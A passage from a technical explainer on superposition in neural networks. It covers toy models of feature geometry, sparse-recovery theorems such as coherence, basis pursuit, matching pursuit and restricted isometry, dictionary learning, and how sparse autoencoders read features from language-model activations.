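The ReLU readout has an R² of 0.89 if each feature is present on a tenth of inputs and 0.99 if each is present on a hundredth. The best linear readout has an R² of 1/2 however rare the features are, because each feature contributes half of the variance of *h*. Researchers often use a linear readout, called a linear probe, to test whether a network represents something. In this example, a probe would score poorly on a feature that a ReLU recovers almost perfectly, so a low score does not show that a feature is absent.

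The alternative is to give the whole axis to French and always read legal text as absent, which has a total error of *p*. Sharing the axis has a total error of 2*p*², so it is better whenever *p* is below one half. This comparison slightly favors sharing, because reading the dropped feature as its average value *p* instead of zero lowers the error to *p*(1 − *p*). Sharing is then better only when *p* is below one third. For features present on a tenth of inputs, the errors are 0.02 with sharing and 0.09 without.

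The two directions in this example have a cosine of −1, which is as far from orthogonal as possible. The arrangement works because the features rarely occur together and because the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it. The same approach fits three features into a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart and cosines of −0.5. When only one feature is active, the ReLU recovers it exactly. But if all three are active with equal coefficients, their directions add up to zero, and no readout can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

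### What the toy models learned

Elhage and colleagues left the choice of arrangement to training. Their toy model squeezes a list **f** of *d* artificial coefficients into *m* numbers and then tries to restore it:

**h** = W**f**, **f**′ = ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**).

Each coefficient is zero with probability *S* and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The transposed table Wᵀ reads each feature with its own direction. The offsets **b** are adjustable and can be negative, which lets the ReLU remove small positive errors as well. Training minimises the average of

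L = Σ *I*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f*′ᵢ)²,

where *I*ᵢ is a fixed number that specifies how important feature *i* is. The researchers generated the coefficients themselves, so they knew the true features and could look up their directions after training.

In one experiment, a model had 5 dimensions in which to represent 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were dense, the model represented the five most important ones orthogonally and did not represent the other fifteen. As the features became sparser, it began to represent more of them in opposite pairs, starting with the less important features and eventually including the most important. A version without the ReLU represented only the top five at every level of sparsity, as expected from the argument about linear readouts.

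The loss helps explain the change. It is a sum with one term for each possible number of active features, weighted by how often inputs with that number occur. If each of 20 features is active on 1% of inputs, about 91% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. For those inputs, negative interference adds nothing to the loss, because the ReLU turns it into zero, the correct answer. If each feature is active half the time, almost every input has several active features, which distort one another.

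To study the geometry, Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature receives:

*D*ᵢ = ‖**w**ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(**ŵ**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ)².

Here **ŵ**ᵢ is **w**ᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature *i* itself. A feature orthogonal to all the others gets 1, and each member of an opposite pair gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. As sparsity changed, these fractions clustered at a few values, which correspond to regular shapes, rather than varying smoothly.

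| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Cosines within the group | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.33 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |

Each group occupied its own subspace, at right angles to the other groups. So most pairs of features were exactly orthogonal and a few overlapped heavily, rather than all pairs overlapping slightly. Both patterns can have the same total squared overlap. If 60 features form 30 opposite pairs in 30 dimensions, their squared cosines add up to 60 (counting each pair twice), the minimum that the Welch argument allows. An even spread with the same total would give every pair an absolute cosine of about 0.13. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the model may favor small separate groups because the loss would be very high if many features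 interfered at the same time.

"Toy Models of Superposition" reports a good chance that the shapes formed by its feature directions are partly peculiar to the toy model, and considers superposition itself more likely than its geometry to carry over to real networks. The shapes are also sensitive to small changes. Five equally important features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs, form a regular pentagon. If one feature becomes slightly more common, the others move away from it. If it instead becomes rare enough, the model drops it and rearranges the remaining four into two opposite pairs.

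The result for dense features has exceptions too. If all the features are equally important, many sets of axes are equally good, and the model represents mixtures of features rather than choosing individual ones. Shi and colleagues also cite a calculation by Tom McGrath for two independent features in one dimension without an offset. When both features are important and not very sparse, the best solution can give them the same direction, with weights of about 0.71 each.

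### How a network divides its dimensions

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) treat the fraction *D*ᵢ as a resource, which they call capacity. They prove that the capacities of all the features add up to at most the number of dimensions. As in economics, the best allocation gives a feature more capacity until the next bit would reduce the loss more elsewhere. A feature gets a whole dimension if even the last bit of it reduces the loss more than it would elsewhere, and nothing if even the first bit reduces the loss less.

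They solve this exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ *v*ᵢ*f*ᵢ², with fewer neurons than features. The weight *v*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. If the features are independent, with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a kurtosis of κ, the expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σ(‖**w**ᵢ‖² − *v*ᵢ)² + 2 Σ(**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features, counted in both orders. The first sum is the cost of giving features the wrong strength, which includes leaving them out. The second is the cost of overlap. Kurtosis multiplies only the first, so when κ is large, dropping a feature costs much more than letting it overlap with others.

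When the kurtosis κ of the coefficients is at most 3, the value for a Gaussian, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. Above 3, features share dimensions if their importance is between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ, where λ is the importance at which a feature gets a dimension of its own. For example, a coefficient that is nonzero with probability *p*, and uniformly distributed between −*a* and *a* when it is nonzero, has a kurtosis of 1.8/*p*, so sharing becomes worthwhile once *p* is below 0.6. At a *p* of 0.1, the kurtosis is 18, and every feature with more than about 12% of the importance λ gets some capacity.

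Varimax also needs a kurtosis above 3 to recover independent factors, so in this model the heavy tails that make sharing worthwhile also make the coefficients non-Gaussian enough to identify their axes. But the varimax theorem does not cover dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, which sharing creates. Shi and colleagues also point out that the threshold of 3 depends on the quadratic loss, so it is not a general rule for when networks use superposition.

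Scherlis and colleagues find that in this network, unlike in the ReLU model, all the features that share dimensions form one large group instead of small polygons. Features with less capacity have shorter vectors. The grouping matters for interpretability because every neuron in one large group mixes many features, while small separate groups allow a choice of axes on which each neuron mixes only a few.

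Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove how much superposition can reduce the loss when features are very rare. They replace the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, and allow negative as well as positive coefficients. Storing two features in opposite directions doesn't work here, because a negative coefficient on one looks the same as a positive coefficient on the other. But cubing shrinks small numbers much more than large ones, so it reduces an interference of 0.1 to 0.001 and leaves a coefficient of 1 unchanged.

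The gain is the reduction in squared error compared with always guessing zero. If each feature is active with probability *p*, orthogonal directions or a linear readout give a gain proportional to *pm*. With superposition and a cube, the gain can be proportional to *pm*³ if there are more than *m*³ features and *p* is below about 1/*m*³. Inputs this sparse activate, on average, at most about one of the *m*³ features that the network represents. The exact gain for less sparse inputs is an open question, but with well-behaved coefficients it cannot grow faster than *m*.

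To prove that the larger gain is possible, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner use results about finite fields to construct *m*³ directions whose cosines are all at most a constant times 1/√*m*. This case best fits the idea of many slightly overlapping directions. Random directions are not quite good enough for the proof, because their largest cosine is greater by a factor of about √(log *m*). The proof doesn't show that training finds such an arrangement. However, when they optimised the weights numerically for 6,000 features in 10 and 15 dimensions, the gain at small *p* grew in proportion to *p*, as the theorem predicts.

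### Features that occur together

All the results so far assume independent features, but the features of real text are correlated. Elhage and colleagues found that how their toy models represent correlated features depends on how much room there is. With enough room, features that occur together get orthogonal directions, even if each overlaps with features from other groups. With less room, they lie side by side, so that their interference is positive. With even less, the model merges two correlated features into one direction that represents their sum. Features that never occur together tend to get opposite directions, since sharing an axis causes little error.

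Prieto and colleagues explain why positive interference can help. Suppose two features always occur together with equal coefficients, and the network represents both on a single axis, each with weight 0.71. Reading out the first feature with an inner product then gives 0.5*f*₁ + 0.5*f*₂, which equals *f*₁ because the two coefficients are equal. Half of the correct value comes from interference by the second feature. More generally, if the coefficients of *d* features vary in only *m* independent ways, *m* dimensions can hold all of them, and even a linear readout can recover them without error. The earlier limit on linear readouts does not apply because it assumed uncorrelated features.

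Grouping correlated features also requires smaller weights. If a network relies on the ReLU to remove interference, every feature needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about *d*. If correlated features support one another, the total is only *m*. Weight decay, a common training method that penalizes large weights, therefore favors this grouping.

Prieto and colleagues first tested this with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, like those of the months of the year. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the ReLU model arranged the features' directions in a circle. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12, each feature had its own dimension. In their models of words from Wikipedia, the clusters of related words were distinct with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but weight decay restored them at 800.

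The months form a ring in these models because January occurs more often in the text with December and February than with August. "Christmas" lies near December, so the presence of "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". In a model with 1,000 dimensions, a linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, even though no two of their directions were orthogonal. The network could barely reconstruct words related to the Beatles when they occurred alone, but R² rose above 0.5 when they occurred in their usual context. In 81% of the passages that mention "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. When similar words occur without "Beatles", the negative offset and the ReLU suppress the false positive.

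The two mechanisms can therefore coexist in one network. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear readout to reach that threshold. So a large cosine can reflect a relationship between concepts rather than a failure to separate features. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls overlap between related concepts "structural interference", as distinct from incidental interference. In its example, five features form two orthogonal groups, one for a hand game and one for a coin, and the features within each group overlap. A method that only extracts features would return five separate vectors without showing these groups.

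Some rings and clusters have causes other than correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to state the direction from one US city to another, using data in which each pair of cities appeared only once. The network stored each city's two coordinates as two continuous values, forming something like a map. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the part of each city's vector that encoded the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only that part. The cities' vectors lie close together or far apart because of where the cities are on the map, and the network has only two features to store, both active for nearly every city.

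## If the directions are known, how does near-orthogonality let the coefficients be read?

Suppose we know every feature direction in a layer and want the coefficients behind one activation **h**. Infinitely many lists of coefficients can produce the same **h**, so we need a way to choose the right one. Signal-processing researchers worked out much of the theory for this in the early 2000s, for recordings and images that mix different kinds of pattern. For example, a recording of a few clicks and a few pure tones is a short sum if the dictionary (the set of patterns we can add together) contains both, but a long one if it contains only one of them.

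### Signal and interference

If all the directions have length 1, the plain inner-product readout of feature *i* is

**w**ᵢ · **h** = *f*ᵢ + Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Suppose that at most *k* coefficients are nonzero, that none is larger than 1 in absolute value, and that no two directions have an absolute cosine above μ, the mutual coherence of the dictionary. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, add up the worst case: each active feature contributes at most μ to the error, so the total is at most *k*μ. For an active feature it is at most (*k* − 1)μ, because a feature does not interfere with itself.

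If every active coefficient equals 1, the reading is at most *k*μ for an absent feature and at least 1 − (*k* − 1)μ for an active one. A threshold can therefore separate the two groups if *k* < ½(1 + 1/μ).

The worst-case error can be much larger than the typical error. For 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine between any two is about 0.19. With ten active features, the bound on the error is therefore 1.9, while the typical error is only 0.11. Unequal coefficients cause a separate problem, because a coefficient of 0.05 is too small to distinguish from errors of 0.11.

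### The coherence theorem

In 2003 David Donoho and Michael Elad proved that the same limit on *k* works for coefficients of any size if we look for the sparsest code as a whole instead of reading each feature separately. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives the theorem and its proof. If **h** = W**f** and **f** has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) nonzero entries, then **f** is the only code for **h** that is this sparse, and it also has the smallest L1 norm of any code for **h**.

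The proof that **f** is unique uses the spark of the dictionary, the smallest number of atoms whose weighted sum can be zero when every weight is nonzero. If two different codes produce the same **h**, their difference **e** satisfies W**e** = 0, so **e** has at least as many nonzero entries as the spark. The two codes together have at least as many nonzero entries as **e**, so if one has fewer than half the spark, the other must have more than half.

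The coherence puts a lower limit on the spark. Taking the inner product of W**e** = 0 with atom *i* shows that |*e*ᵢ| is at most μ times the sum of the absolute values of the other entries of **e**. If **e** has *p* nonzero entries and *e*ᵢ is the largest, that sum is at most (*p* − 1)|*e*ᵢ|, so (*p* − 1)μ must be at least 1. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and the limit in the theorem is half of that.

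Minimising L1 works because of the same inequality, which implies that no entry of **e** contributes more than a fraction μ/(1 + μ) of **e**'s L1 norm. The *k* positions where the true code is nonzero therefore contribute at most *k*μ/(1 + μ) of that norm, which is less than half if *k* is below the limit. Moving from the true code to another one can reduce the code's L1 norm only at those *k* positions and increases it by more at the others, so every other code has a larger L1 norm.

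This matters because searching directly for the sparsest code is impractical. There are about 4 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 10 atoms from 4,096. Basis pursuit instead minimises the L1 norm among the codes that reproduce **h** exactly. This is a linear programming problem, which efficient algorithms can solve.

### How few features the theorem covers

At the Welch bound, the smallest possible coherence, 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of 0.033, and the theorem covers up to 15 active features. For random directions with a largest cosine of 0.19 it covers up to three, and at 0.2 only two. By comparison, the GPT-2 SAE in the description-length example has 65 active atoms in 768 dimensions. The *Qwen-Scope* SAEs have 81,920 atoms in 5,120 dimensions and use 50 or 100 at a time, more than the 37 the theorem could cover at most, even if the dictionaries reached the Welch bound.

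The limit on *k* grows slowly with layer size. With many more atoms than dimensions, the coherence is at least about 1/√*m*, so the limit is at most about √*m*/2.

But codes that the theorem doesn't cover may still be recoverable. Bruckstein and colleagues point out that any *m* random atoms in *m* dimensions are linearly independent with probability 1, so the spark is *m* + 1. In 768 dimensions, every code with up to 384 nonzero entries is therefore the unique sparsest code for its vector. The coherence theorem leaves out nearly all of these codes because its bound depends only on the most closely aligned pair of atoms in the dictionary. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, calls coherence "a blunt instrument" for this reason.

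Tropp's alternative is cumulative coherence, the largest possible sum of the absolute cosines between one atom and *k* others. In a long sequence of atoms where each has a cosine of 1/5 with the next, 1/25 with the one after, and so on, the coherence theorem covers only two active atoms. But the cosines between any atom and all the others add up to less than ½, which Tropp proves is enough to recover any number of active atoms. Cumulative coherence helps little with random directions. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, each has an absolute cosine above 0.1 with about 23 others, so the sums grow quickly and the guarantee covers at most five active features.

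### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit finds a sparse code one atom at a time:

1. Start with a residual equal to the activation.
2. Take the inner product of the residual with every atom, and choose the atom for which it is largest in absolute value.
3. Add that inner product to the atom's coefficient, and subtract the corresponding multiple of the atom from the residual.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the residual is small enough.

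After choosing each atom, orthogonal matching pursuit also refits the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far to make the residual as small as possible. The residual is then orthogonal to all of these atoms, so the method never chooses the same atom twice.

Orthogonal matching pursuit recovers every code with *k* nonzero entries if *k* < ½(1 + 1/μ), the same limit as for basis pursuit. If *a* is the largest absolute coefficient, the reading for its atom is at least *a*(1 − (*k* − 1)μ) in absolute value, while the reading for any inactive atom is at most *ak*μ. Below the limit, the largest reading therefore belongs to an active atom, and the same argument applies to the residual at each later step. The method works even when the coefficients are very unequal, because it removes the large ones before finding the small ones. With 10 active features, 4,096 atoms and 768 dimensions, the search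 takes roughly 30 million multiplications.

Above the limit, the two methods can give different answers. In the made-up layer with French at (1, 0), legal text at (0, 1) and verse at (0.6, 0.8), the coherence is 0.8, so the theorem covers only one active feature. The French poem has two, with coefficients of 2 for French and 1 for verse, and its activation is (2.6, 0.8). Matching pursuit reads 2.6 for French, 0.8 for legal text and 2.2 for verse, so it picks French first. Subtracting 2.6 times the French direction leaves (0, 0.8), which it wrongly attributes to legal text. Basis pursuit picks the code with the smallest L1 norm, which here is the true one, since 2 + 1 is less than 2.6 + 0.8. But it fails on a French contract with coefficients of 3 for French and 4 for legal text, because a coefficient of 5 for verse alone gives the same activation with a smaller L1 norm.

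Tropp gives a more precise test for a particular set of active atoms. It approximates each absent atom as closely as possible by a combination of the active ones, then adds up the absolute weights. If the total is below 1 for every absent atom, both orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit recover every code on those active atoms. For the French poem, legal text equals 1.25 times verse minus 0.75 times French, so the total is 2 and the test fails. It also fails for the contract, where verse equals 0.6 times French plus 0.8 times legal text, for a total of 1.4.

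### Three directions at 120 degrees

Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane are spread out as far as possible, and their cosines of −0.5 meet the Welch bound. But they add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three coefficients never changes the activation. No decoder can therefore distinguish all three being equally on from all three being off, or the coefficients 5, 4 and 4 from 1, 0 and 0.

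With a coherence of 0.5, the theorem covers one active feature, and the example shows why it could not cover two. The first two directions add up to the negative of the third, so a code with coefficients of 1 on those two gives the same vector as a sparser code with a single −1. Tropp shows that the limit is also exact for *m* + 1 equally spaced directions in *m* dimensions. If we know that coefficients are never negative, we can rule out the code with −1 and recover two active features, but still not three.

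Near-orthogonality alone does not remove the problem. In 768 dimensions, 769 equally spaced directions have cosines of only −0.0013, but they still add up to zero. Those features can be confused with an empty input only when all 769 are active. In a dictionary made of separate triangles, like some of those in the toy models, three active features are enough, even though nearly all pairs of directions are exactly orthogonal. So we also need to know how groups of directions combine.

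### Restricted isometry

The restricted isometry property is a condition on groups. For a group size *s*, it requires that

(1 − δ)‖**f**‖² ≤ ‖W**f**‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖**f**‖²

for every code **f** with at most *s* nonzero entries, where ‖**f**‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The smallest δ that works is written δₛ. If the atoms in every such group were exactly orthogonal, Pythagoras's theorem would make δₛ zero, so a small δₛ means that every group of *s* atoms is nearly orthogonal. For pairs, δ₂ is simply the coherence. For the three directions at 120 degrees, δ₃ is 1, because the code (1, 1, 1) has a squared length of 3 but produces a vector of length zero.

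Two codes with *k* nonzero entries each differ in at most 2*k* entries. If δ₂ₖ is below 1, a nonzero difference between them can't produce the zero vector, so different codes always give different activations. Basis pursuit needs a somewhat stricter condition to find the code. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) quotes Emmanuel Candès's result that δ₂ₖ below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, is enough.

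Candès's result also covers noise if we require the code to reproduce **h** only approximately. This matters because a real network's activations may contain parts that no feature in the dictionary accounts for. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov explain in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (2006) that a small disturbance can in general change the sparsest code drastically, but recovery is stable if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favorable structure.

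In high enough dimensions, restricted isometry allows many more active features than coherence does, because it accounts for overlaps cancelling. The overlaps among random atoms have mixed signs, but the coherence bound treats them all as being as large as the worst one and pushing in the same direction. For a typical group of *s* random atoms, ‖W**f**‖² lies between about (1 − √(*s*/*m*))² and (1 + √(*s*/*m*))² times ‖**f**‖². With 20 atoms in 768 dimensions, these factors are 0.70 and 1.35, whereas the coherence bound allows a total overlap of 19 × 0.19 = 3.6 and so guarantees nothing.

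The property must hold for every group. The number of groups grows roughly like exp(*s* log(*d*/*s*)), but the chance that a given random group fails shrinks exponentially with *m*. A dimension proportional to *s* log(*d*/*s*) is therefore enough to make it likely that no group fails. This is why *k* can grow almost in proportion to the dimension, rather than to its square root.

In a layer of 768 dimensions, however, Candès's condition loses its advantage over coherence. A typical group of 2*k* random atoms violates the condition once *k* reaches about 14, and the worst groups violate it at much smaller *k*. Among 4,096 random atoms, we can expect some group of six to violate it, so the condition guarantees recovery for at most two active features, no more than coherence does. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so basis pursuit can succeed with many more active features.

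Restricted isometry is also much harder to check. Finding the coherence of 4,096 atoms takes 8.4 million inner products, but computing δₛ exactly is NP-hard in general, so researchers don't expect an efficient method for large dictionaries. They usually get the property by choosing the atoms at random, whereas a trained network's directions are learned. Shi and colleagues therefore caution that applying such a guarantee to a trained network requires evidence that its directions have the property.

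### How many dimensions each readout needs

Basis pursuit and matching pursuit adapt to each activation, whereas a plain readout applies the same linear map to all of them. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a linear map needs to read every feature to within ε, for every combination of up to *k* active features with coefficients between −1 and 1.

Because the worst error is at most *k*μ, cosines below ε/*k* are enough to keep it below ε, and random directions achieve this in about 4*k*² ln(*d*)/ε² dimensions. This grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its dimension. For ten active features and an error of ½, the formula gives about 33,000 dimensions for a billion features. But it gives about 13,000 for 4,096 features, more than three times the 4,096 needed to give each feature its own dimension.

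Garg and colleagues also prove that no other choice of vectors does much better. The readout vectors can differ from the feature directions. For example, French at (1, 0) and verse at (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6, but the readout vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) recover both coefficients exactly, because each is orthogonal to the other feature's direction. When there are many more features than dimensions, the readout vectors cannot all be orthogonal to every other feature's direction. The proof shows that with too few dimensions, some readout vector must overlap by more than ε/*k* with at least 2*k* other features. At least *k* of those overlaps have the same sign, so an input on which these *k* features are active produces an error above ε. The number of dimensions needed is therefore at least proportional to (*k*²/log *k*) log(*d*/*k*).

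Because the readout vectors can be chosen separately, feature directions can also be easy to read without being nearly orthogonal. Garg and colleagues start with nearly orthogonal vectors, add one long vector to all the feature directions, and add a different long vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, to all the readout vectors. The feature directions are now almost parallel to one another, but the interference stays small. If the feature and readout vectors all have lengths close to 1, the feature directions must be nearly orthogonal to keep the interference small.

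For features that are either on or off, adding an offset and a ReLU to the linear readout doesn't significantly reduce the number of dimensions needed. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if it can separate inputs with a feature from inputs without it, a threshold on the linear reading can too. This is compatible with the toy models, where the ReLU made superposition worthwhile, because those models minimised the average error and could fail on rare combinations of features. Here the readout must work for all combinations.

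Vompa shows that fewer dimensions are needed if the readout doesn't have to work for every combination of active features. If the directions are random and the active features are chosen independently of them, (2*k*/ε²) ln(2*d*/*p*) dimensions are enough for a plain readout to keep every error below ε with probability 1 − *p*. This number grows in proportion to *k* rather than *k*². By this formula, 768 dimensions can handle seven active features out of 4,096, with every error below ½ in 99% of cases. But features that occur together often have similar directions, as they did in the models of Wikipedia text, so the active features in a real network are not independent of the directions.

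| Readout | Dimensions needed, up to constants | Combinations covered |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map (Garg and colleagues) | *k*² log *d* | All |
| Plain inner products, random directions (Vompa) | *k* log *d* | Nearly all |
| Basis pursuit, random directions | *k* log(*d*/*k*) | All, with exact recovery |

The difference matters for SAEs because a standard SAE computes its coefficients with a single linear map, followed by a ReLU or a rule that keeps only the *k* largest. If the 25,000 atoms of the GPT-2 SAE had random directions and 65 of them had a coefficient of 1, a plain readout would have a typical interference of 0.29 and would give more than 1,000 absent atoms an estimated coefficient above ½. Vompa argues that a network can refine its estimates over several layers, so it might store features that such SAEs cannot read.

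To test whether a better readout helps in practice, Vompa trained SAEs with 32 active atoms on one layer of the image model CLIP and one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B. On CLIP, a standard one-step SAE explained 70% of the variance of the activations. An SAE that used matching pursuit explained 76%, as did one that corrected all its coefficients 16 times, keeping the 32 largest each time. On Qwen3-4B, all three explained 99.9%, but replacing the original activations with their reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 0.10 for the one-step SAE, 0.04 for matching pursuit and 0.13 for the repeated corrections.

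Vompa attributes matching pursuit's advantage on Qwen3-4B to a few very large coefficients, whose contributions the method subtracts before looking for smaller ones. Both alternatives take many times more computation than the one-step SAE. The improvements also can't be attributed to the readout alone, because each SAE learned its own dictionary, and a different way of computing coefficients can lead training to different atoms.

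## Can the directions be found when nobody knows them in advance?

The methods in the last section start from a known dictionary. With a trained network, researchers have only a large collection of activations and must work out the directions and coefficients together. Signal-processing researchers call this problem dictionary learning.

We can list the atoms in a different order, double an atom's length while halving its coefficients, or reverse the signs of both, and still get exactly the same activations. At best, then, we can find the directions up to order, sign and scale. If the data and the assumptions allow only one answer apart from these changes, the directions are identifiable.

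### When only one dictionary fits the data

Hillar and Sommer prove in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) that sparsity can make the directions identifiable. Suppose each activation combines at most *k* of *d* directions, and no two sets of coefficients with at most *k* nonzero entries give the same activation. If the data contain enough examples of every possible set of *k* directions, then only one set of *d* directions can reproduce every activation exactly using at most *k* directions for each.

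If only one feature is active at a time, the activations in the made-up layer with French at (1, 0), legal text at (0, 1) and verse at (0.6, 0.8) lie on three lines through the origin. A dictionary of three atoms that uses one atom per text must have an atom along each line, so it must be the true dictionary. If two features can be active at once, each pair of atoms spans a plane, and two planes that share an atom intersect along that atom's line.

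If activations are exact sparse sums, the angles between the lines do not matter, provided the lines are distinct. The coherence theorem shows that near-orthogonality is one way, but not the only way, to guarantee that different codes give different activations when the codes are sparse enough. Real activations are not exact sparse sums, so noise would make two lines separated by a small angle hard to tell apart.

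The theorem also requires an enormous amount of data. With random coefficients, *k* + 1 examples of each set of *k* atoms are enough, but for 10 active features out of 4,096, that is about 4 × 10³⁰ activations. Most of these sets would never occur in real text. The proof also gives no practical way to find the dictionary.

### Two methods with guarantees

*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) requires far less data but allows only as many atoms as dimensions. It assumes that each coefficient is independently nonzero with the same small probability, and equally likely to be positive or negative. The atoms can then form any basis, even one whose directions are almost parallel.

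Their argument uses readouts, which are inner products of one fixed vector with every activation. Each readout is a weighted sum of the features' coefficients. Suppose each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others. A readout that isolates one feature is nonzero on 5% of inputs, while a readout that mixes two is nonzero on about 9.75%. The sparsest readouts are therefore the ones that isolate a single feature. If the feature directions form a basis, such a readout exists for every feature, because some vector is orthogonal to all the other directions however much they overlap.

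Spielman and colleagues prove that the answer is unique once the number of activations reaches a constant times *m* log *m*, where *m* is the number of dimensions. For 768 dimensions, that is about 5,100 times the constant. To find the sparse readouts efficiently, they minimise the readout's L1 norm. This provably works with about *m*² log² *m* activations if at most about √*m* features are active at once, which is about 28 for 768 dimensions. They also show that methods of this kind fail when the number of active features reaches about √(*m* log *m*).

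The argument fails when there are more features than dimensions, because no set of readouts can isolate every feature. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) instead uses near-orthogonality to test whether two activations share a feature. The inner product of two activations is a sum over pairs of active features, one from each activation. Each pair contributes the product of its coefficients times the cosine between its directions. A shared feature contributes a large term because its cosine with itself is 1, and near-orthogonality keeps the other terms small.

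For example, suppose each activation has five active features with coefficients of 1 or −1, and the directions are random in 768 dimensions. The 25 terms from different features typically sum to about 0.18, whereas a shared feature adds or subtracts 1. But in the made-up layer, where legal text and verse have a cosine of 0.8, the test would wrongly indicate that a contract and a poem share a feature.

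The method then sorts the activations into overlapping groups, one for each feature. An activation with five active features belongs to five groups. Within a group, the activations vary most along the direction of the feature they share, which gives a first estimate of that direction. Repeated averaging refines the estimate. With 10 of 4,096 features active in each activation, the theorem requires a few million activations, up to a constant factor.

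The guarantee requires the nonzero coefficients to average zero, be independent of one another, and not be too small. Any three features may occur together at most a constant factor more often than chance predicts. The number of active features must also be below a small constant divided by μ log *m*, which is lower than the limit for known directions by about a factor of log *m*. For 768 dimensions log *m* is 6.6, and the coherence theorem already covered only three active features for 4,096 random directions, so this theorem guarantees nothing at that size. A second version drops the requirement that coefficients average zero, which brings it closer to the usual model of neural networks, where coefficients are never negative. In this version, the number of active features can be at most about the fourth root of the number of dimensions, or five features in 768 dimensions.

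### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that conventional dictionary learning runs a separate search for the code of every activation, which is too slow for modern language models. An SAE replaces this search with a small network, which processes an activation **h** as follows:

1. The encoder computes a reading for each latent, E**h** + **b**. Each row of the table E is the readout vector of one latent, and **b** contains adjustable offsets.
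2. A sparsifying step σ sets most of the readings to zero. The remaining readings are the coefficients, **z** = σ(E**h** + **b**).
3. The decoder multiplies each atom by its coefficient and adds the results to a fixed vector: **ĥ** = D**z** + **c**. The columns of D are the atoms.

Training adjusts E, **b**, D and **c** in small steps to reduce a loss averaged over many activations. In the original design, the sparsifying step is a ReLU and the loss is

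L = ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σ |*z*ᵢ|.

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. Without a limit on atom length, the SAE could double every atom and halve every coefficient, which would halve the penalty without making the code sparser. Training therefore usually keeps every atom at length 1.

The L1 penalty also makes coefficients too small. Suppose an activation consists of one atom with coefficient *a*. If the estimated coefficient is *z*, the loss is (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is lowest at *z* = *a* − λ/2. With a λ of 0.2, a coefficient of 1 becomes 0.9, and any coefficient below 0.1 becomes 0.

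A TopK SAE avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest readings for each activation. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, so some can use more than *k* latents and others fewer. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, leaving readings above the threshold unchanged and setting the rest to zero. In all these designs, some latents can "die", that is, stop being active on any input. Barez and colleagues put the share of dead latents at 10–50% in poorly tuned SAEs.

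Unlike matching pursuit, the encoder computes all its readings in one pass, so it cannot subtract one latent's contribution before reading the next. If the rows of E equal the atoms, a TopK SAE that keeps two latents picks the right features for the French poem, with readings of 2.6 for French and 2.2 for verse. But its reconstruction is 2.6 × (1, 0) + 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.92, 1.76), much larger than the true activation, (2.6, 0.8).

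The encoder's rows need not equal the atoms, so training can improve the encoder. The readout vectors from the last section, (1, −0.75) for French and (0, 1.25) for verse, give the right coefficients for the poem. But the same verse vector gives 1.25 for a plain legal text at (0, 1), which contains no verse. Even an SAE with the true atoms may therefore fail to achieve the exact reconstruction that the uniqueness theorem requires, and training may favor false atoms that better suit a one-pass encoder.

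### What theory adds about SAEs

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified SAE that uses the same vectors for reading and writing and has no offsets or L1 penalty. They prove that the true directions minimise the loss if the features are so sparse that almost every activation contains at most one, and if no two directions have a positive cosine similarity. If the SAE also has as many latents as there are features, no other dictionary achieves an equally low loss.

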